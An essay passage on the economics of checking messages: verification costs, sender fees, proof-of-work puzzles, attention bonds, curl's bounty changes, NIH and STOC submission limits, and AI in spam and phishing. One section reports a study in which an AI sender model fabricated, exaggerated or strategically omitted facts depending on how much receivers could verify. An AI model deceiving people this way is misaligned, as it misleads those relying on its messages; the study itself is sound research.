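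Most receivers don't treat every message the same way. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked when two parties to a contract should pay to verify something that only one of them knows. In the insurance version, a person may suffer a loss that the insurer can't see without investigating. If the parties must decide in advance exactly which reports to verify, the best contract is a policy with a deductible, under which the insurer investigates every loss above some size and pays nothing for smaller ones. Debt works the same way, since a lender accepts fixed payments and examines the books only when the borrower says it can't pay.

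In Townsend's model, a payment that nobody verifies cannot depend on what the other party reports, because that party would report whatever paid best. A shop that refunds any claim under $50 without checking it should expect many claims for $49. Similarly, if 2% of payment requests are dishonest and checking one costs $10, checking is worthwhile only for requests above $500. A fraudster who knows this will ask for $499 several times. The shop could refuse small claims, as insurers do, or check some of them at random. Townsend found that random verification can be better for both parties than a fixed rule.

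Time is often limited too, regardless of the wage. The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of rational inattention, in which people can take in a limited amount of information and choose what to learn about and how precisely. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, who study rational inattention in organizations, quote Kenneth Arrow's remark that the scarcity of information-handling ability is essential to understanding how organizations behave.

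When a receiver has limited time, making one check can mean skipping another. Suppose a clerk has an hour for phone calls, enough for four, and each call costs $10. On a quiet day, a call that prevents an average loss of $30 is worth making. On a busy day at the end of the month, it may take the place of a call that would prevent an average loss of $400. The clerk should rank requests by π*L* per minute of checking and start at the top. If the last calls that fit into the hour still save far more than $10 each, the firm should pay for more hours.

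The theory also allows for partial attention. The clerk can compare an account number with the one on file in a few seconds and needs to call only if they differ.

### When there are more messages than anyone can open

Anderson and de Palma study the earlier decision of how many messages to open. In their model, a receiver opens messages until the effort of opening another equals the average benefit from one. Senders keep sending until the least profitable of them only breaks even, given the chance that its message is opened. If recipients open half their mail, a firm that would earn $1 from an opened letter will spend up to 50 cents to send it. Each sender ignores how its letter makes others less likely to be opened. When recipients throw a letter away, they ignore the sender's loss. Anderson and de Palma report that Americans left 46% of bulk mail unopened.

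When there is this much mail, a small tax on sending removes the least profitable letters and gives the rest a better chance of being opened. Whether recipients gain depends on which letters disappear. If the least profitable letters are also the least useful, the average letter improves and recipients open more. If all letters are equally useful, recipients gain nothing, as in the inspection game. If the most profitable letters are the least useful, the tax removes the more useful ones. Fraud probably fits this last case, because a fraudster who earns $1.72 on a 5-cent email can pay a higher tax than many honest senders.

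Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, makes a more optimistic argument for making messages expensive. Senders know what their messages contain, so they can screen them more easily than receivers can. If sending is cheap enough, a tax on messages can make all senders better off, provided they get the revenue back or know accurately enough who is interested. With the tax, an honest firm would stop writing to people who are unlikely to care. The screening argument doesn't apply to a fraudster, who already knows the message is worthless to the recipient and sends it anyway if doing so is profitable.

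Overload can also be deliberate. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) examines how people with an interest in a decision try to influence what the decision-maker pays attention to. It shows that even a single source may choose to overload the decision-maker, and that competition between sources can leave the decision-maker knowing less. A company that has to disclose an awkward fact to a regulator might therefore put it in a 3,000-page filing. Every page could be true, so the regulator has to look for the page with that fact instead of verifying pages at random.

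### An experiment with a checking budget

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how well AI models decide what to check. One model, the sender, played a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller. It saw a private profile with 12 or 24 attributes and wrote a message about it. Another model, the receiver, read the message and estimated the whole profile. The receiver had tools that could verify half of the attributes, but it lost points each time it used one and was allowed to check at most a third of the profile. The sender lost points if a check exposed a lie. Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 rounds with each size of profile.

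Good judgement about when to check improved the receivers' scores far more than slightly better judgement about the sender. With the smaller profiles, their accuracy scores ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86, while their checking costs ranged from 0.28 to 1.03. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as the others but checked so much that its average score was −0.20, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 mini.

Mahmud and colleagues gave one receiver, Grok 4.1 Fast, profiles showing how often the most successful receivers had verified each kind of claim and how much they had spent. With the larger profiles, its checking costs fell by about 19% and its overall score rose about 6%, with no loss of accuracy. A written budget might help human receivers too, though nobody tested that.

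They also conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". This is true of four of the models. The fifth, GPT-4.1 mini, was the worst at both, and including it leaves almost no correlation.

Grok also wrote some of the most convincing messages, and Mahmud and colleagues think this probably made receivers less sceptical of claims they hadn't verified. When the researchers removed the receiver's tools, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When they let the receiver see the truth about everything the sender mentioned, Grok mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead.

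Receivers can't always treat such omissions as a bad sign. Economists have an old argument that they can, because the best sender reveals everything to stand out, then the second best does, and eventually only the worst has any reason to stay silent. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that this can fail when the receiver has only a few options, such as yes or no. Suppose a foundation funds projects if it expects their quality to be at least 7 out of 10, and each applicant's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 10. If all applicants truthfully say "at least 5", their average is 7.5 and the foundation funds everyone. An applicant with a 10 gains nothing by saying more, so applicants with a 5 or 6 don't stand out by staying vague. To avoid funding them, the foundation has to ask for the exact score.

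### Sorting by stakes, reversibility and prior contact

To use the rule, a receiver needs rough values for π, *L*, *B* and *s*, and can get them by answering three questions about a message.

Whether to check a message depends partly on how much harm acting on it could do. A message that asks for nothing seldom needs a check, unless it might change an important belief. Acting on a request to change a supplier's bank details puts every future payment to that supplier at risk, even if the request mentions no amount.

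If the action can be undone, *L* should include only the amount the receiver would expect not to recover, plus the cost of trying. If a household has a 90% chance of getting back a $300 card payment, *L* is about $30, and a $5 check is worthwhile only if π is above 17%. If it has only a 10% chance of recovering the same sum sent by bank transfer, *L* is $270, and the check is worthwhile if π is above about 2%.

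If the receiver can confirm, without relying on the message, that it has dealt with this sender before, π is lower for a request that follows the usual pattern, such as the normal monthly invoice payable to the usual account. Past dealings lower π much less for a request that breaks the pattern.

The figures below are invented, but a small business could replace them with its own.

| Message | π | *L* | *B* | *s* | Check if π is between | Decision |
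|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier's usual invoice, same account | 0.01% | $2,000 | $50 | $5 | 0.25% and 90% | Accept |
| Regular supplier's new bank details | 2% | $20,000 | $200 | $10 | 0.05% and 95% | Check |
| Regular customer's request for a $15 refund | 5% | $15 | $20 | $5 | 33% and 75% | Accept |
| Stranger's offer of cheap printer ink | 5% | $200 | $4 | $5 | Never | Discard |
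| Stranger's investment offer | 95% | $10,000 | $100 | $40 | 0.4% and 60% | Discard |

π is the hardest of these to estimate. A business that has handled 500 changes of bank details without a fraud may feel safe, but the true share could still be as high as 0.6% (this is the upper limit at 95% confidence). Checks are worthwhile above 0.05%, so the business would need about 6,000 honest requests in a row before its record justified dropping them. Even then, the record might be clean only because the checks kept fraudsters away.

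When the stakes are high, the clerk doesn't need a precise estimate of π. The clerk should call about new bank details whether π is 0.1% or 90%, so it makes sense to have a fixed rule for such requests and judge only the others individually.

### How a trusted name or a deadline defeats the rule

The rule fails if the message itself persuades the receiver that π is low. Suppose 2% of emails about new bank details are fraudulent, and one arrives with the contractor's name, the right building site and the project manager's initials. The clerk assumes that every honest contractor would know all this but only one fraudster in 50 could. Dividing the odds of fraud by 50 lowers the clerk's estimate from 2% to 0.04%. The expected loss now seems to be about $8, so the clerk skips the $10 call.

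If software lets every fraudster find the same details, those details are no evidence of honesty and π is still 2%. Skipping the call then saves the firm $10 but loses it $400 on average, a net loss of $390. A needless call would cost only $10. Because wrongly skipping a call is so much more expensive, details that a sender could have looked up should never be a reason to skip a check, though a wrong detail is a good reason to make one.

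Prior contact can mislead in the same way when the sender created it. Two months of friendly messages don't show that a stranger is honest, since a romance scammer would send them too. A supplier's record of delivering bricks for two months is better evidence because it would be expensive for a fraudster to imitate.

A deadline gives the receiver less time to notice anything odd, so familiar details may be enough to convince them. It also makes checking look expensive. Suppose the email adds that the contractor's crew will leave the site unless the money arrives by noon, and losing the crew would cost the firm $5,000. If the clerk believes that calling means missing the deadline, the call seems worthwhile only if π is above about 20%, instead of 0.05%. But the deadline is another unchecked claim by the sender, and a 15-minute call will seldom make anyone miss it. A contractor who really is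 in a hurry also has good reason to answer.

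## Charging senders, taking deposits and limiting submissions

Calling every contractor to confirm new bank details costs a firm money even when no one attempts fraud. Whoever runs an inbox or submission channel can shift part of the burden of checking onto everyone who writes in, including honest senders, by charging a fee, setting the sender's computer a task, holding a deposit, limiting how many messages one person may send, or asking for something that takes effort to produce.

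### How high a fee would have to be

The fully automated phishing email from the 2024 experiment costs about $0.05 and earns $1.72, so a fee would have to exceed $1.67 a message to make it unprofitable. A smaller fee may achieve little, because receivers in the inspection game check less when fraud costs more.

Bulk spam is much easier to make unprofitable. One campaign of 350 million messages made $2,731, less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Postage of a hundredth of a cent would have cost its sender $35,000, while a charity writing to 10,000 supporters would have paid $1. At $1.67 a message, the charity would pay $16,700. Postage high enough to stop tailored fraud would drive out a lot of honest mail, and it still wouldn't stop a request for new bank details that earns $200 on average.

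The effect of a fee also depends on what it buys. In 2006 Yahoo and AOL were planning to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, who studied information systems at Boston University, predicted in BU Today's *how to kill spam dead in its tracks* that this would reduce deceptive email but increase unsolicited advertising. An advertiser who can afford the fee gets past the filter, and the recipient who has to read the advert receives none of the money.

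### Paying with computer time

Collecting tiny payments from millions of strangers requires a payment system that email never had. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed replacing the payment with computation. For each message, the sender's computer would solve a moderately hard problem whose answer the recipient's computer could check almost instantly. One of their examples is finding a square root modulo a large prime, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by that prime. The recipient's computer can check the number with one multiplication, although finding it takes many.

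Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, uses a simpler puzzle. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer tries one number after another, hashing each with the recipient's address and the date, until a hash begins with, say, 20 zeros. This takes about a million attempts, while the recipient needs to compute only one hash to check the result. Since the address is part of the puzzle, the sender can't reuse the answer for anyone else.

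Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, suggested making the sender's computer spend about ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message. If running a computer costs $1 a day, ten seconds cost about a hundredth of a cent. That is 15 times what the spam campaign earned per message, so a spammer who had to pay for the computers would give up. But the puzzle would have to run for 40 hours to add $1.67 to the cost of a phishing email.

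Spammers often don't pay for the computers they use. Solving the campaign's 350 million puzzles would have kept about 40,000 machines busy for a day, but a spammer who had hijacked that many could have done it at their owners' expense.

Ben Laurie asked Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, how hard a puzzle would need to be for a scheme Laurie was considering. Clayton (2004) recalls in *Proof-of-work analysis* that he told Laurie the scheme wouldn't work, and the two then did the sums to make sure. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be to hold back spammers who use hijacked machines.

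A computer running around the clock could send at most 1,750 emails a day if each required a puzzle that took about 49 seconds, or 250 if the puzzle took nearly six minutes. At first sight, the burden of either limit looks small. Of the real customers' computers studied, 93.5% sent fewer than 75 emails a day, 1.56% sent more than 250, and 0.13% sent more than 1,750.

But spammers can solve puzzles all night, whereas most people send email during the day. When Laurie and Clayton looked at hourly rates, 1% of senders exceeded the higher limit and 13% exceeded the lower one. Some of these were mailing lists, which recipients could exempt. The others would have had to send less or wait for their email to go out. Some spammers earned enough per sale to buy the computers they needed, and Laurie and Clayton judged it impractical to keep spam from hijacked machines down to 1% of email.

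A puzzle also takes longer on a slow computer than on a fast one, so it burdens people with old equipment most. Dwork and colleagues wanted puzzles that depend on the speed of a computer's memory, which varies much less between machines than processor speed does. Such puzzles are fairer, but they don't help against hijacked machines. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

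Two later ideas would have burdened honest senders less. Adam Back, replying to Clayton, explained that he used Hashcash to reduce false positives rather than requiring it. Mail with a solved puzzle was less likely to end up in the spam folder, and mail without one was no worse off than before. The researchers Camp and Liu proposed setting harder puzzles for unfamiliar senders. The CircleID article reports that a computer sending mail for the first time had a more than 95% chance of sending spam. Most of the useful information in Camp and Liu's scheme comes from the sender's history, and the puzzle delays the few honest newcomers.

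### Puzzles for people

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve more easily than software, such as reading distorted letters. Websites use them mainly to stop programs from opening accounts or filling in forms in bulk. Spammers responded by hiring people to solve them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found that the price charged by services selling this labour fell from nearly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 to about $1 in 2009.

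A fraudster who pays $1 per thousand tests spends a tenth of a cent on each. An honest person who spends ten seconds on a test loses 11 cents' worth of time at $40 an hour, about 100 times as much. Someone with poor eyesight may not be able to pass the test at all.

CAPTCHAs can still help against bulk abuse. If an email account can send 100 messages before the provider closes it, a CAPTCHA at sign-up adds a thousandth of a cent to each message, which is slightly more than the spam campaign earned per message. For the phishing email, the same CAPTCHA raises *c* from 5 cents to 5.001 cents.

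### Deposits that the receiver can keep

With a deposit, an honest sender can get the money back. Loder and colleagues describe a deposit they call an attention bond. To write to someone, a stranger puts up an amount the recipient has chosen, and a third party holds it. The recipient reads the message, then either lets the sender have the money back or takes it. People already in the recipient's contacts deposit nothing.

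The scheme uses what senders know. In an earlier version of the paper, Loder and colleagues argued that designers should focus less on the information in a message and more on the information the sender has. A stranger offering a translator work can be fairly sure of getting $5 back. If 2% of recipients would keep it, the expected cost is 10 cents. Someone sending fake invoices should expect to lose the $5 whenever a recipient looks closely.

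Loder and colleagues found that a bond can do better than a perfect filter in certain limited cases. Suppose an advert would earn its sender $2 but waste $1 of the recipient's time. A perfect filter would block it. If the recipient instead asks for a $1.50 bond and keeps it, the sender and the recipient each gain 50 cents. A $1.50 tax would also let the advert through, but the recipient would get nothing for reading it.

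Let *F* be the deposit, and suppose receivers check a share *q* of messages, catch every fraud they check and keep its deposit. The fraudster always pays *c*, earns *R* if nobody checks and loses *F* if somebody does. The average profit is

(1 − *q*)*R* − *qF* − *c*

which is negative if

*q* > (*R* − *c*) ÷ (*R* + *F*)

For the phishing email, a $5 deposit lowers the share of messages the receiver needs to check from 97% to about 25% (1.67 ÷ 6.72). If each check costs $5, a receiver who commits to checking that share spends an average of $1.24 per message instead of $4.85.

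The figures below apply the formula to frauds from earlier sections.

| Fraud | *c* | *R* | Share to check, no deposit | 5-cent deposit | $5 deposit | $500 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake $50 renewal notice | $0.05 | $0.50 | 90% | 82% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Automated phishing email | $0.05 | $1.72 | 97% | 94% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Bank-details request, written with AI | $2 | $200 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 28% |

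A deposit works only if it is large compared with what the fraud earns. Van Alstyne told BU Today that his plan would make spammers pay recipients a few cents for each unwanted message. A 5-cent deposit would have been plenty against the bulk spam campaign, since the spammer would have lost money once one recipient in 6,400 claimed it. But 5 cents would barely affect the sender of the phishing email, and even $5 would hardly matter to a fraudster who is after a company's payments.

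Deposits also help when checks are imperfect. The check that catches only 80% of frauds could not deter the phishing email on its own, but with a $5 deposit, checking 31% of messages is enough. However, if the same check wrongly rejects 5% of honest messages, honest senders lose an average of about 8 cents per message, which is more than the fraudster spends to write and send one.

Letting recipients keep forfeited deposits gives them a reason to check messages they would otherwise ignore. Checking the sham survey cost $2 and saved only $1.50 on average. With a $5 deposit, the recipient would also collect $5 on half of the surveys, raising the average value of a check to $4. Fake renewal notices would remain a problem because only 3% of notices are fake, so a check would still be worth only $1.65.

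The formula assumes that the sender gets the deposit back if nobody checks. Fewer checks are necessary if the third party holds the deposit long enough for victims to discover the fraud and claim the money. If senders eventually lost the deposit on every fraudulent message, a deposit above $1.67 would deter the phishing email with no checks in advance. Honest senders would wait longer to get their deposits back.

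### Why attention bonds didn't catch on

Recipients can abuse deposits by keeping them regardless of what the message contains. Employers on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. If each applicant deposited $5, a fake job advertisement could make about $300 in that time. Sending forfeited deposits to charity would remove this temptation, but it would also remove the recipient's reward for checking. A journal or grant-maker might be safer to trust with deposits than a stranger, because it has a reputation to lose and deals with the same people for years.

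Deposits would burden poor senders even if every recipient were honest. Five dollars is about nine minutes' pay at the average American wage the phishing study used, but nearly an hour's pay at the Russian average. Somebody who applied for 60 jobs would have $300 tied up until the employers returned it, which a well-funded fraudster could manage more easily than many job seekers could.

Hijacked computers are a problem for deposits too. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, argued that they might make the scheme infeasible. A program that can send email from someone's computer could presumably also post that person's deposits. A fraudster who has broken into a contractor's email account needs no deposit to reach firms that already have the contractor on their lists of approved senders.

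The email expert John Levine objected on his blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice, that the system would cost billions of dollars to build. He also said people would hate it because it would be a constant source of fraud and scams. It would need accounts for almost everyone who sends email, and someone to settle disputes over very small sums.

No large email provider adopted attention bonds, probably partly because it was hard for either recipients or senders to join first. The first recipients to demand a deposit would have lost mail from honest strangers who had no way to pay it, while senders had no reason to open accounts until many recipients asked for them. Back mentioned a similar concern about Hashcash. A provider could install a spam filter, however, without asking anyone else to change. Filters also stop almost all bulk spam, which was most of the problem that bonds were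 meant to solve. They are less of a substitute for bonds against tailored fraud, where a single message can do a lot of damage.

### curl stops paying for reports

Some institutions can't ignore strangers, because a few of the messages they get are important. curl is a free program for transferring data, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. The project used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws.

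AI made it easy to write a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw, and a reporter risked nothing and might win a reward. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours apiece. At $40 an hour, that is $60 to $480 per report.

According to LWN, Stenberg first tried milder measures. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming deterred some of them, but not enough. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

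Ending payment for reports lowers the sender's return instead of raising the cost, and it requires no payment system. Within weeks of curl doing this, it was receiving substantially fewer reports, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again*. He wasn't sure why, since curl had moved its reporting to a different website at the same time. The move turned out to be a mistake, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, its previous platform, still without paying for reports.

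By April the junk had gone, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, a share as high as before AI-written reports became common or slightly higher. More of the remaining reports also pointed to ordinary bugs. People from more than two dozen other software projects told him they were seeing the same trend. Not all of those projects had just ended a bounty, so better AI models probably account for much of the improvement.

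The decision took income away from researchers, including honest ones. Some may have left, but the number of genuine reports went up, so curl does not seem to have lost many.

Stenberg (2026) notes in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, with hours or days of work per issue. That month the project received about ten new reports a day for a spell, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At the earlier estimate of the time per report, that rate would mean 15 to 120 hours of work a day for a team that then had seven members.

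curl has responded by rationing attention. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In October it cut the number of proposed code changes that a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. And since 26 October it has told people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions were quickly judged to be less than high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He expects the amount of work per report to stay the same but hopes more people will share it.

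These measures also have drawbacks. During the July closure, honest researchers had to wait up to a month to report flaws that an attacker might also have found. Public reports give attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before curl's users install the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. He can't discard minor reports either, because if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability, the researcher can appeal and someone else will register it.

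A deposit would not fit this case well. About five in six reports are not confirmed as vulnerabilities, although many of them describe real bugs. A researcher who couldn't predict how the team would classify a finding might keep quiet rather than risk $50.

### The NIH limits applications

A quota takes no money from honest senders, but it works only if the institution can tell people apart. If a new identity costs *i* dollars and the quota allows *n* messages per identity, a sender who keeps buying identities pays an extra *i*/*n* dollars per message. A quota would have added almost nothing to the costs of curl's banned reporters, who could open a new account for free.

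The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, know who is applying, and since 25 September 2025 they have accepted at most six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count towards the limit, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* gives the same limit for 2026 and counts applications by the round in which the NIH's advisory councils consider them.

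The NIH explained its limit on applications in a Federal Register notice (2025). Some investigators had been submitting large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI, which could unfairly strain the review process. The NIH had evidence of investigators using AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

The limit affects only about 1.3% of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*. Some of them are presumably honest scientists who lead several projects or need to resubmit applications that nearly succeeded.

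For the same reason, the limit barely reduces the total number of applications. Suppose that 13 investigators in every 1,000 submit ten applications a year and the rest submit two. A limit of six would remove 52 of the 2,104 applications, or about 2.5%. If AI then led all the others to submit six, the total would almost triple without anyone breaking the rule. The limit protects reviewers from the few people who would submit 40 applications each, but thousands of others can still submit a few more.

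The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, and UCSF requires its investigators to certify that theirs comply. A dishonest applicant can easily tick this box, and curl's experience with its declaration form suggests that many people will tick it whether or not it is true. The requirement may therefore mainly lead scrupulous applicants to give up a useful tool.

### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

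STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, lets each author appear on at most five submissions to its 2027 conference. Its organizers are concerned that AI can now produce papers on important open problems for authors who don't understand them. Authors must also give their names, which earlier editions kept from reviewers, and the submissions are public. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that people should be willing to stand behind their work and should submit complete papers, not drafts rushed out for the deadline.

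STOC also requires authors to record a 20- to 30-minute talk about each paper. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must be visible and give the talk personally, though AI may help with slides and editing. The committee treats a paper as withdrawn if no video arrives by 16 November 2026.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so this requirement adds to *c* without necessarily adding to *s*. They may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. If a video takes three hours to prepare, it costs an author who understands the paper $120 of time. An author who doesn't understand it has to learn the material first, or read from a script and risk someone noticing.

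The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without the new rules. In early November, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. The videos were not yet due, so the final number may be lower.

The total might have been higher without the rules, since submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that the committee gives as a comparison, tripled in a year to 60,000. But the total still more than doubled despite the limit of five, and the same could happen at the NIH. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, which should make it clearer whether the videos screen out papers their authors can't explain.

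Most of the burden falls on authors. Preparing 1,665 videos at three hours each would take almost 5,000 hours. Making a video may be harder for people who speak English poorly or dislike being filmed, and little-known authors lose whatever protection anonymity gave them. Under STOC's call for papers, anyone who needs an exception can ask the committee chair. Submissions grew, so the rules probably didn't keep large numbers of honest authors away, but we can't tell from the growth how many stayed away or who they were.

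Other conferences are considering similar rules. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026), open until 4 January 2027, is asking researchers in the same field about limits, videos and public archiving for another leading conference.

The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI instead set a fee of $100 per submission for its 2026 edition and promised to spend the proceeds on supporting reviewers. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) waives the fee for a paper if none of its authors appears on any other submission. The waiver is meant to spare people with only one paper, but a student who writes with a supervisor doesn't qualify if the supervisor is also an author of another submission. If three reviewers spend four hours each on a paper, their time is worth $480 at $40 an hour, so the fee covers about a fifth of it. The fee is small for a well-funded laboratory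 but could be a serious obstacle for an author without a grant.

### When effort stops being evidence

STOC's organizers are asking for videos partly because a well-written paper no longer proves that its authors understand it. Job applications now have the same problem. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright point out in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026) that applications and business pitches are often informative only because good ones take knowledge and effort that not everybody can supply.

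Suppose a tailored cover letter is worth $10 to an applicant because it improves their chance of getting a job. A capable applicant can write one in ten minutes, which costs $6.67 at $40 an hour. A less capable one needs half an hour, which costs $20, and doesn't bother. An employer can therefore tell the two apart by who sends a letter, even if its contents are forgettable. If AI lets both applicants produce one in a minute, for 67 cents, both will send one and the employer can no longer tell them apart this way.

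Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before such models became widely available, but not afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Compared with the market before AI, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because this is the extreme case, the figures probably overstate the effect wherever employers can still learn something from a letter.

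Two other studies suggest that letters have become less informative but not worthless. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool on the same website. Applicants with access to it wrote more closely tailored letters and heard back from employers more often, and the letters of weaker writers improved most. Only a minority of applications used the tool, yet the correlation between tailoring and hearing back roughly halved. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models mainly improved the standard passages of letters, which recruiters care less about, so applicants got no more interviews. Recruiters who knew that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written by a person, but this helps only if recruiters can recognize those letters.

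This change harms honest applicants in much the way a badly designed charge would, although nobody imposed it to keep out bad ones. Employers can no longer tell capable workers from the others, so capable workers lose jobs and employers make worse hires. Cui and colleagues found that employers came to rely more on reviews from previous clients. Reviews are harder to produce with AI than letters, but a capable newcomer doesn't have any yet, and a good letter used to be a way to get the first one.

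## Delegating checks to software, platforms and other people

Delegated verification means having software, a platform or a specialist check messages on the receiver's behalf. It can save a lot of time because many people can benefit from the same check. For example, if a fake invoice is sent to 10,000 people, their email provider can delete every copy after one person reports it. But the provider has to recognize the other copies, which is harder when each one is different.

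### How filters beat bulk spam

Early spam filters followed handwritten rules, such as blocking any email that mentioned a certain drug. Learned classifiers work out the rules from examples. A simple version counts how often each word appears in email users reported as spam and in other email. If "refinance" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of other email, finding it multiplies the odds that an email is spam by 40. The program does this for every word and blocks the email if the final odds are high enough. Each report adds to the counts, which improves the filter for all the provider's users.

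Providers also share blocklists of internet addresses that have sent spam. A provider can refuse email from these addresses without reading it. In 2011, Yahoo used blocklists to reject 80% of the email sent to it, according to Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam*.

Spammers found ways around these defences. They misspelled words so that classifiers wouldn't recognize them. They opened accounts with email providers, sent spam to themselves and voted that it wasn't spam. They sent email from botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses weren't yet on any blocklist. Filters could catch up because bulk spammers had to send millions of similar messages to make money, and some recipients reported them.

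Large providers catch up faster because they receive more reports. Suppose a campaign reaches one account in 1,000, and one recipient in 1,000 reports it. A provider with 300 million accounts gets 300 reports, while a company that runs its own email for 1,000 employees receives one copy and probably no report. Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail firms' share of the market grew from 55% to nearly 85%. This advantage may be one reason, though free storage must have helped too. Concentration also makes false positives more serious, because when one of these firms blocks an honest sender, that sender loses a large part of its audience.

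### What unique messages still have in common

A language model can rewrite a whole message for each recipient. Heiding and colleagues argue that this makes filters for known malicious text obsolete. If 10,000 fake invoices are all worded differently, a filter that uses only the wording of a reported invoice will block just that one.

Most fraud hasn't reached that point. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used AI models to classify 6,000 reported phishing emails. The models labelled 3,937 as targeted, but rated only 8.6% of those as personalized. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam conversations posted on Reddit since 2020, and more than 95% were similar in meaning but not in sentence structure. Lu and Butler expect this to make detection harder. It does defeat filters that compare sentence structure, but filters that compare meaning can still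 learn from other people's reports.

Fraudsters also reuse things that are harder to change than words, such as phone numbers, websites and bank accounts. KT, a South Korean phone company, uses AI to identify numbers that fraudsters are probably using. The police and phone companies block them at once, and the owner has seven days to object before losing the service. DigitalToday reports that this system blocked 9,822 numbers after it started in January 2026. Over a six-week comparison, phishing reports to the police fell 25%, from 10,496 to 7,843. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to KT's software, because there was no comparison group and the police and phone companies had launched their joint blocking system only the previous November. DigitalToday does not report how many of the blocked numbers belonged to honest people.

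Quickly blocking the phone numbers fraudsters use raises *c*, however original their messages are. If a fraudster pays $10 for a new number and reaches 1,000 people before the police block it, the number adds one cent per target. If the fraudster reaches only 20 people, it adds 50 cents per target.

Defenders can also target the servers that scams share. SK Telecom and the police analysed malicious phone apps and identified 475 servers behind them, according to the OECD's *AI System Prevents Large-Scale Voice Phishing Losses in South Korea* (2026). This work protected 643 people in three months.

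Pooling fails if nobody submits the evidence. Lu and Butler found 31,288 links in the scam messages they studied and looked them up on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus programs. Nobody had submitted 22,344 of the links, and no program had flagged another 5,729. At least one program had flagged the rest, about one link in ten. Among links from 2025, 90% had never been scanned.

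### How much language models catch

A model that analyzes the meaning of a message might detect a fraud that nobody has reported. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. The model detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones.

Claude caught all nine emails by human experts but missed ten of the 53 everyday phishing emails, its only misses in the test. AI models wrote the other 301 phishing emails following the researchers' own instructions, so the high overall score is weak evidence of how well Claude would detect another fraudster's emails. Eighteen legitimate emails are also far too few to measure false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Showing that the rate is below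 1% would take about 300 legitimate emails in a row without a mistake.

Lu and Butler ran a much larger test and got worse results. They asked four models, as an ordinary user might, whether each of their scam texts looked like a scam. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of them. LLaMA 3.3, which anyone can download, missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest conversations. All the models did worst on "wrong number" scams, which begin with an innocent message apparently meant for someone else. Fake postal and road-toll notices were among the easiest to catch.

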